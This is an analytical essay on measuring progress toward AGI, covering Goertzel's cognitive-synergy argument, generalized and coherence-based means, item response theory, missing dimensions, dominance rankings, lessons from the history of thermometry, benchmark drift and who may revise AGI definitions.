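The short list omits mathematics because the other dimensions already provide most of its information, so a buyer can probably ignore it. Long-term memory is missing because the data contained no information about it, and the company should test it again as soon as any system scores above zero.

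## What an incomplete profile shows about overall progress

A list of omissions shows what evaluators left out, but not how close the measured part comes to AGI. People still estimate that distance. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He may have meant a share of the distance or how convinced he was. Estimating a share of the distance requires a rule for combining dimensions into a total and some assumption about the unmeasured dimensions. It also requires partial progress to be visible, which some AGI researchers doubt.

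### Why a partly built AGI might fail every test

In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), Ben Goertzel wrote that recognizing human-level AGI is not so hard, but that judging incremental progress toward it is much subtler. Three years later Goertzel and Wigmore suggested a reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence on limited computing power is "tricky". Small changes to a system's design can make a large difference to what it can do.
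2. It depends on *cognitive synergy*, which Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, later described as several processes helping one another past bottlenecks.
3. For any given task, someone could build a much simpler program that does it better than a partly finished AGI.

They illustrate synergy with an imaginary AGI that needs ten components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They don't believe such a neat list exists. There may be many routes to AGI, and one might need only seven components, but a system with five of those seven would still be badly impaired.

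If synergy were the only difficulty, evaluators could still measure the little that an unfinished system does. The third premise causes the trouble, and Goertzel and Wigmore call the combination *tricky cognitive synergy*. They argue that a component is more complicated and harder to build if it must cooperate with nine others. They had found this with their own system, OpenCog. On a test of story comprehension, a program written only for stories would therefore beat the six-component system, and the scores would make the wrong system look closer to AGI.

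They concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. This conclusion suits their own project, which has no such results, but they said that they had proved nothing and would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, recognized the problem from patients with brain injuries. Psychologists can reliably detect poor planning, but planning needs several processes to work together, so it is hard to tell which one the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would isolate a single process, but they are also the easiest for narrow programs to solve.

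### Replies to the argument

Other readers proposed tests that might escape the problem, and Goertzel answered most of them.

| Proposal | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Use a prize for compressing text, which rewards good prediction | Small improvements to existing compressors win small gains, and these say little about AGI |
| Combine many different tasks in one test | A bundle of specialized programs could win, and the ranking depends on how much each task counts |
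| Have a machine generate the tests | Someone still has to choose which kinds of test it generates most often |
| Require a record of how the system learned its skills | A developer could program the finished skill and reveal it in stages |

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave the reply about learning history. He would accept a coffee-making robot as progress only if it had learned its way up to making coffee. Goertzel thought this sensible but open to cheating. He also granted that developers who trust a particular design can measure progress within it. He considered it hard to devise a measure based only on what systems accomplish, so that it would work for people with different theories of AGI.

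Goertzel then described a test that might work. Evaluators would give several systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until their components worked together well enough, and that they would then make a large jump followed by steady progress.

### Language models as a test case

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and mostly private, so they come fairly close to the test Goertzel described. OpenAI reports scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% with the standard harness. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability, though not AGI. This looks a lot like the predicted jump.

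The results from before the jump fit the argument much less well. When Sol scored 7.8%, it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, finished Pokémon FireRed, and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. No specialized program had proved the conjecture, so simpler programs do not beat an unfinished general system at every task. Dedicated software may still be the better choice for chess, but the premise can rule out every test only if it holds for *every* task.

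Developers now often build specialized systems around general ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on limited hardware without internet access. The entries are built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to "any single component". This supports a mild form of synergy and counts against the idea that narrow programs make general ones look useless.

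Goertzel could reply that language models are not partial AGIs. In an IT Brief UK article on the prospects for 2026, he wrote that scaling up current language models probably won't produce AGI. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* lends this view some support by describing the piecemeal work of improving the models' knowledge. Perhaps they resemble a large bundle of specialized programs. But if a system this broad doesn't count as a partial AGI, it is hard to say what would, and the hypothesis becomes almost impossible to test. Its more modest claim, that one missing component can hold back many abilities at once, has held up better.

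### When steady progress looks like a jump

This example shows how a late jump might arise. Suppose a system has ten components that all improve at the same pace. Each has a level between 0 and 1, and the system's overall ability is the *product* of the ten levels.

| Level of every component | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
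| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test of the whole system would detect almost nothing until the components were about three-quarters finished. Most of the gain would come at the end, even though no component had sped up. If evaluators could test each of the ten components separately, a profile would show the progress throughout.

The choice between mean and product matters even more for uneven systems. Here are two imaginary ones.

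| | Nine components at 1, one at 0.1 | All ten at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Weakest component | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The system with one severe weakness ranks slightly ahead by the ordinary mean but behind in every other row. The product is awkward for comparing lists of different lengths, since ten levels of 0.9 give 0.35 but twenty give 0.12. The geometric mean corrects this by taking the *n*th root of a product of *n* levels.

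All the means in the table belong to one family, the *generalized means*:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the levels, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest level as p falls toward minus infinity. Anyone who reports a single AGI percentage has chosen a value of p, usually 1, or some other rule for combining the levels.

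### The coherence-based measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025), Fares Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. Fourati applied this measure to the ten domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, while the current version of their paper gives 57%.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
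| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean would normally be zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of one thousandth would give 31%, and a floor of one billionth would give 8%. The average over all values of p is less sensitive to the floor, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

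A small real improvement in memory would make a much bigger difference. This table applies the formula to GPT-5 at different levels of long-term storage, with the other nine domains unchanged.

| Long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as tested | 58% | 24% |
| 1% | 58% | about 36% |
| 30% | 61% | about 55% |
| Left off the list | 64% | just under 60% |

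Learning to retain one thing in a hundred would add about 12 points to the overall score, though users would hardly notice. Fourati also considers the 30% case, as a speculative "GPT-6?", and takes the large gain as a sign that improving the weakest ability matters most. That may be true of real systems, but the formula would produce the gain whether or not poor memory limited their other abilities.

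As outside evidence, Fourati compares the scores with results on other benchmarks. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5 scored about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for the standard model at high effort, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of very hard reasoning questions. These matches are weak support, because a benchmark's percentage depends on how hard its questions are. GPT-5's score on an easier set of puzzles would have been close to 58%.

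The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning when the five parts of that ability are combined with a weighted arithmetic mean. With a weighted geometric mean, Fourati gets 19%, because the model scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. For hearing, the same change lowers the score from 60% to about 1%. A strict measure therefore gives higher scores when the categories are broad, because averaging within a category can hide a zero.

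Reporting several means is more useful than debating which one is right. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a proposed ranking of how efficiently organizations use AI models, compares arithmetic and geometric means. The choice hardly matters if the two give similar rankings, but if they differ a lot, a high arithmetic mean depends on strengths that offset a real weakness. For GPT-5, the gap between 58% and 16% reveals such a weakness, even though the 16% means little by itself.

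### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

A formula can't establish whether a strong ability compensates for a weak one. Researchers can test this with item response theory. With two abilities θ₁ and θ₂, there are two simple ways to combine them:

- *Compensatory:* P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)
- *Non-compensatory:* P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

σ is the theory's S-shaped curve, and d, b₁ and b₂ are difficulties. Suppose all three are zero. A system with abilities of 3 and −1 and a system with abilities of 1 and 1 both have a sum of 2, so the compensatory model gives each an 88% chance. The non-compensatory model gives the uneven system 26% and the even one 53%. Researchers can see which model predicts real answers better.

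*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one ability can compensate for another, using 1,040 planning questions and 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered with step-by-step reasoning, without it, and with files for keeping notes. Adding a second, compensating ability to the statistical model barely improved its predictions of held-out answers, and accuracy stayed at 84.7%. When the two abilities could not compensate for each other, accuracy rose to 86.1%, and the predicted probabilities improved more clearly.

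Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* is working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. *Structural enumeration* is working out which situations the system could ever reach and which it must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration.

They then tried to change one ability without changing the other. When they gave a Qwen model a complete, verified list of reachable situations, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. The model's estimated structural ability rose, while its operational ability stayed about the same. Asking it to write a program to produce the list instead reduced accuracy to 35.4%, mostly because the programs contained mistakes. This is good evidence that the two abilities are separate and that these questions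 require both. But the models were fairly small, and all the questions came from one benchmark of formal planning problems.

Without such interventions, scores may not show which model is right. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, including one on simulated answers, in which the two kinds of model gave quite similar estimates of skill. Another study found that non-compensatory models need many samples and even then give less precise estimates. The problem is probably serious for AI. Only systems with uneven skills can be used to tell the two models apart, and there may be too few of them, because systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

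ARC Prize tested a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 and varied both its memory and its amount of reasoning, so the results serve as a rough experiment. Only the provider adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Low and maximum effort have nearly equal scores in the adapter column, but their scores differ by a factor of more than three in the standard column. If the score were a memory level multiplied by a reasoning level, the two efforts would be nearly equal in both columns. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for part of the missing memory, much as someone who forgets a conclusion can work it out again. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, using six times as many output tokens when it could not keep its earlier reasoning.

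This comparison has several weaknesses. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness, higher than at low effort. A model that thinks longer may also write better notes, which would improve its memory instead of replacing it. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so small differences deserve little weight. Still, the planning questions and the games give conflicting evidence, and compensation may depend on the task. If so, no single value of p can be right for an overall AGI score.

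### What missing dimensions do to a total

Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has ten equally important dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, and that the arithmetic mean is the right total. Evaluators have measured seven of them, with an average of 0.8. If m is the unknown average of the other three, the full mean is

(7 × 0.8 + 3m) / 10 = 0.56 + 0.3m

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the full mean lies between 0.56 and 0.86. Testing the seven dimensions more precisely would not narrow this range, because its width equals the missing share of the list. If Brockman's 70% were a mean of this kind, a system would need a perfect score on all seven dimensions to guarantee it from those alone.

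Researchers rarely know how many dimensions are missing. If the complete list is longer, the same seven results say less and less.

| Dimensions in the complete list | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

These limits also require every dimension to have a maximum score. On an open-ended scale, such as ADeLe's demand levels, a single unmeasured dimension could raise the mean by any amount.

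The measured scores can be used to estimate the missing ones, since AI systems' abilities usually rise together. If the three missing scores probably lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the full mean probably lies between 0.77 and 0.83. But such estimates can be badly wrong if the unmeasured dimensions are unusual, perhaps because current systems can't attempt the tasks. For example, GPT-5 averaged over 60% on nine of the domains in the Hendrycks scheme but scored zero on long-term storage.

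Under a *weakest-link* rule, the total is the lowest of all ten scores. If only seven have been measured and the lowest of those is 0.5, the total is between 0 and 0.5. Likewise, if all seven measured scores are 0.8, the geometric mean of all ten is between 0 and 0.86.

One low score can show that a system falls short of a weakest-link standard, but high scores can't show that it meets the standard until every faculty on the list has been tested. For example, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile in which a system beats the human median on all ten faculties. Failing on reasoning alone would rule out that profile, but a system that has passed on nine faculties could still fail on the tenth.

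Fourati argues that a percentage can meaningfully express progress toward AGI only if the tests cover every essential faculty, and prefers to call a system with a serious bottleneck unevenly developed rather than assign it a fraction of AGI. By that standard, GPT-5's 24% describes how uneven its ten scores are and shouldn't be read as roughly a quarter of the way to AGI.

### Ranking systems without a total

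Evaluators can sometimes rank two systems without combining their scores. System A *dominates* system B if A is no worse than B on every measured dimension and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. It scores higher on seven and ties on long-term storage, retrieval and speed.

Dominance requires very few assumptions. Any weighted average with positive weights puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4, and no generalized mean puts it behind. The scales don't need equal steps, and a point in mathematics doesn't need to be worth the same as a point in vision, because evaluators compare the two systems on only one dimension at a time. But dominance doesn't show how far apart the systems are or how close either is to AGI.

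An incomplete profile often can't be used to rank two systems, because neither beats the other on every dimension. If two systems' results were unrelated, the chance that one would beat the other on all ten dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about one in 500. Real systems' scores correlate, so this happens much more often, but it becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows.

Fourati's paper includes a useful example, a table of 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17. It also beat GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16 of them, but not on this one:

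| | SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro dominates only its predecessor, but it would have dominated all three rivals if the developers had left out one benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. Its 0.1-point difference from GPT-5.1 on that benchmark is too small to mean much, because a score near 76% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. A sensible evaluator would treat the two models as tied there, and might then say that Gemini dominates GPT-5.1. Evaluators should decide how small a difference counts as a tie before they see the scores.

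An unmeasured dimension can overturn a ranking in the same way, even when every measured difference is large. In the 2023 analysis of HELM scores, for instance, instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. An evaluator who tested only reasoning might conclude that such a model dominates the same model before instruction tuning, and adding a test of next-word prediction would reveal the error.

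If system A is better at planning and system B is better at vision, neither dominates the other. Adding dimensions won't change that for the versions tested, as long as the differences are real. But a system that dominates another on a short list of dimensions may no longer do so when more are added.

A ranking by arithmetic mean can hold even when some dimensions are untested. Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.1 on seven of ten equal dimensions, a combined lead of 0.7. B can overtake A only if its combined lead on the other three is more than 0.7, for example 0.25 on each. An evaluator can consider whether leads that large are plausible for the abilities in question. Under the weakest-link rule, a single missing dimension can reverse the ranking. If A's lowest score is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, a score of 0.2 for A on a newly tested ability puts B ahead, unless B also scores 0.2 or lower on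 it.

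## Revising dimensions when there is no final standard

Testing a new ability can reverse a ranking, so evaluators will sometimes have to change their list of dimensions. Without a finished AGI, they can't check whether the new list is more accurate than the old one. People who measured temperature once had the same problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another." By the 1840s the best thermometers agreed to within a fraction of a degree, although nobody had a true temperature to compare them with. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

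### How thermometers improved

Putting numbers on a thermometer requires a *fixed point*, something that always happens at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early proposals that included melting butter, blood heat, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. Even boiling water was unreliable. Its temperature depends on air pressure, and in 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel but at 100°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the dissolved air from water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

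Scientists made the boiling point reliable enough to use as a fixed point by specifying the conditions for measuring it. A Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard air pressure, and Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. The steam's temperature was steadier, but partly by luck, because ordinary air always contains dust, and without dust steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* quotes Chang's conclusion that fixed points "must be manufactured" if good ones don't occur naturally.

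Two fixed points still don't settle the readings in between. These three thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

To find out which liquid is right, a scientist has to know how each one expands as it warms. If X is the temperature, Y is the height of the liquid and f is the law that connects them, then X = f(Y). Testing f requires known values of X, but the only way to get those is to read a thermometer, which already assumes some f. AI evaluators have the same problem if X is a capability and Y is a test score.

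De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. Where the calculation gave 40°C, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type at least agree with each other. The NYU lecture notes reproduce his results. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354°C and another, made of a different glass, read 360.5°C. Air thermometers stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other even when he filled them with air at different densities. He therefore used air thermometers for everything above 100°C.

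Regnault's test requires no theory of heat and assumes only that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. That makes it hard to dispute, but it can't show that air thermometers are correct, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. If two types had each passed the test but disagreed with each other, the test would have given no basis for choosing between them.

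Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. An instrument that shows only "warmer" or "colder" can resolve this conflict. People first trusted such instruments because they mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted them over touch.

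AI researchers already do the first half of this, which is to check a new test against an older standard. When the 2011 prototype of a universal intelligence test failed to separate people from a simple learning algorithm, they concluded that the test was at fault because it disagreed too much with everyday judgments. A test that passes this kind of check could later correct some of those judgments.

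Agreement between instruments also helped scientists extend the temperature scale to ranges where no instrument was known to be fully reliable. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and alcohol thermometers, which all gave about −40°C. For AI tasks that no person has completed, agreement between several independent estimates of difficulty may be the best evidence available.

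### Where the comparison fails

An index that uses AI models as fixed points depends on companies keeping those models available, whereas a temperature scale can use water, which behaves the same way in every century. The testing company Artificial Analysis had to replace one of the AI models it used as graders because the developer was withdrawing it. A model that anchors a scale can also be withdrawn.

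Developers can train a model on questions like those in a popular benchmark, so using a task as a fixed point can make it a less stable reference. Thermometers don't have this problem, because testing them doesn't change how mercury expands.

The biggest difference from measuring temperature is that an AI dimension may not correspond to one underlying quantity. When two mercury thermometers disagreed, Regnault could attribute the disagreement to the glass, but when two planning tests disagree, either the tests are poor or "planning" covers two capabilities. A later theory of heat gave physicists independent reasons to prefer one temperature scale, and no comparable theory exists for capabilities. Evaluators can use Regnault's test, but they have less reason than he did to expect their instruments to converge.

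### How a test drifts

A test drifts when the same score no longer means what it used to. One cause is saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI progress as outpacing the evaluations built to measure it. CritPt v2, for example, has 70 research-level physics questions, but seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 but counts only the remaining 40 in its overall index. A model that solves 72% of those 40 and all of the other 30 scores 84% on the full set.

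Leaked questions are harder to notice because they may barely affect the rankings. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality, and found a decline of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half annually. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the models' order (the two rankings matched at 0.998, where 1 is identical), but it shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. Similarly, the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all put three bowls of water in the same order but give different temperature gaps between them. Someone choosing the best model might safely ignore a leak that would ruin an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

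Changes to tools and grading cause drift too. Artificial Analysis used to stop programs in its SciCode test after 60 seconds, which failed some that were correct but slow. It later raised the limit to 300 seconds. In an August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three AI graders with one newer model and corrected the tasks in another test. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

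Finally, a system may recognize a test, and could then answer from memory or be more careful than it would be in ordinary use. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's color code, which may be a sign that it recognized the test. Evaluators can check for this by giving a system the same problem in the familiar format and disguised as ordinary work. People should also try both versions, in case the disguise makes the problem harder.

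### A procedure for revising the list

The history of temperature and these kinds of drift suggest the following steps.

1. **Set the rules in advance.** Evaluators publish what would make them split, add or retire a dimension before they see the results that could trigger the change.
2. **Keep some old tasks.** These connect the versions, as fixed points connect thermometers. They should range from easy to hard and stay secret.
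3. **Run both versions on the same systems.** If a model scores 70 on the old version and 55 on the new one with the same harness and settings, the change in the test explains the difference, apart from chance. The comparison should include weaker systems, because a new version may affect them differently. Human results help where they exist, but METR has few for its longest tasks.
4. **Report the break.** Evaluators publish both sets of results, mark the change on any chart and leave the old scores on record. If enough systems took both versions, item response theory can put them on one scale.

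The rules in the first step could look like this.

| Change | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Split a dimension | Two kinds of task within it give different pictures of the same systems, while separate tests of each kind agree |
| Add a dimension | Systems with nearly equal profiles repeatedly get different results on important tasks, or a system first shows an ability that all earlier ones lacked |
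| Retire a dimension | In two rounds of testing, leaving it out doesn't worsen forecasts for new systems, even on tasks that should require it |

Saturation alone is a reason to write harder tasks, not to retire the dimension. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September because models had saturated it, but that didn't make scientific reasoning less important.

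#### A planning score that splits in two

Suppose evaluators measure planning with two kinds of task. In one, the system knows everything at the start and has to make a plan. In the other, conditions change halfway and it has to revise the plan. For each kind they write two separate tests, A and B, with 400 tasks each. These are invented results for four systems.

| System | Making, test A | Making, test B | Revising, test A | Revising, test B | Overall planning |
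|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| 2 | 78% | 82% | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| 3 | 72% | 68% | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| 4 | 58% | 62% | 82% | 78% | 70% |

The evaluators had announced that they would split the dimension if tests A and B of each kind agreed within 10 points for every system and the gap between making and revising plans varied by more than 20 points across systems. A and B never differ by more than 4 points. The gap ranges from 40 points in favor of making plans (System 1) to 20 points in favor of revising them (System 4), so it varies by 60 points.

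A and B agree, which satisfies Regnault's test and makes poor measurement an unlikely explanation. System 4 is better at revising plans, so revising isn't simply harder either. If new tasks and other systems show the same pattern, the evaluators should report two dimensions. A company whose projects often change course would then choose System 4, even though all four systems tied on the old score.

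Scores from before and after this split are still comparable, because the evaluators can average the two new scores to get the old one. But they have to adjust the weights in any total. If planning was one of ten equally weighted dimensions, it counted for 10%, and as two of eleven it would count for 18% unless each half gets half the old weight.

### The Intelligence Index in 2026

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, whose version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026, including four in September. VentureBeat reports that the January version cut the top score from 73 to 50 or below. Anyone who joined the scores from before and after this change without marking the break would conclude that AI had suddenly become much worse.

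In October Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5. This table adds up the weights of the tests it kept and changed.

| | Share of version 4.3 | Share of version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it kept | 40% | 35% |
| Tests it replaced with revised versions | 35% | 35% |
| Tests it removed | 25% | – |
| Tests it added | – | 30% |

The company reported that the change widened the gap between open-weight models and the leader from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leader was Claude Opus 5.5. The two added tests, one of scientific research tasks and one of coding in real software projects, account for at least 6 of the 12 points. Open-weight models may be weaker at this kind of work. Their developers may also have trained more heavily on the old public tests, which would have made the earlier gap look too small. New private questions in the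 style of the old tests would help distinguish these explanations.

Version 5 follows much of the procedure above. Artificial Analysis kept some tests, disclosed that the gap had changed, and raised the share of private questions or answers to 60%. It also launched a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory to track models on one continuous scale. The timing of updates is more open to question. The company said in September that it had held back changes during major model launches, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving quickly. Both decisions are reasonable, but rules announced in advance would make it easier to check that the timing didn't favor anyone.

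One of the revised tests also shows why splitting scores is useful. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both got 78% on reasoning, so the whole difference came from knowledge, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

### Who may move the threshold

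Revisions to a definition of AGI can also determine who gets to claim success. A company could drop the tasks its model fails, and its critics could add new ones whenever a model passes. In June, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed DAF-AGI, a framework for judging whether a definition can settle public claims that AGI has arrived. It rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

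- *Operationalizability*: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- *Generality*: it requires either a broad range of abilities, fixed in advance, or success in situations the system wasn't prepared for.
- *Explicitness on autonomy*: it makes clear whether the system must set its own goals.
- *Reference standard*: it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
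- *Procedural stability*: its results remain comparable over time.

A high rating for stability requires a threshold set in advance, numbered versions, a record of changes, and revisions that apply only to future results. Old results must also remain interpretable.

A separate, unscored audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't calculate a total, because it would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. These are the ratings for five types of definition.

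| Basis of the definition | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human psychometrics (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
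| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of them is rated high for stability. The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 shows why the framework treats stability and authority separately. ARC Prize announced and justified the change openly, which the audit records as good practice. But ARC-AGI-2 is much harder, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and stability is only partial.

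These ratings are the judgments of one person, who also selected the definitions. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and a professional interest in the framework's success, and provides scoring rules so that others can test whether they reach the same ratings. Until someone runs that test, the criteria are more useful as a list of questions than as a way to measure systems.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows why the audit matters. According to Aguilera Briones's reconstruction from public accounts, the 2019 terms let OpenAI make the initial decision on whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, since some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until then. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The reason isn't in the public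 documents. OpenAI could have reasons to declare AGI early, such as raising money, and reasons to delay, such as avoiding regulation, so an outside observer can't assume that an interested party will always push the threshold in the same direction.

Aguilera Briones distinguishes refinement from moving the goalposts by asking who can change a criterion and what public justification they have to give. As a simple safeguard, evaluators can also report the verdict under both the old and new versions of the criterion, with dates. Suppose a system passes a 2026 test and then fails a harder one introduced in 2027. If the definition of AGI stayed the same and the first test missed something it requires, the evaluators can explain what was missed. If they changed the definition, they should say so and leave the 2026 pass on record.
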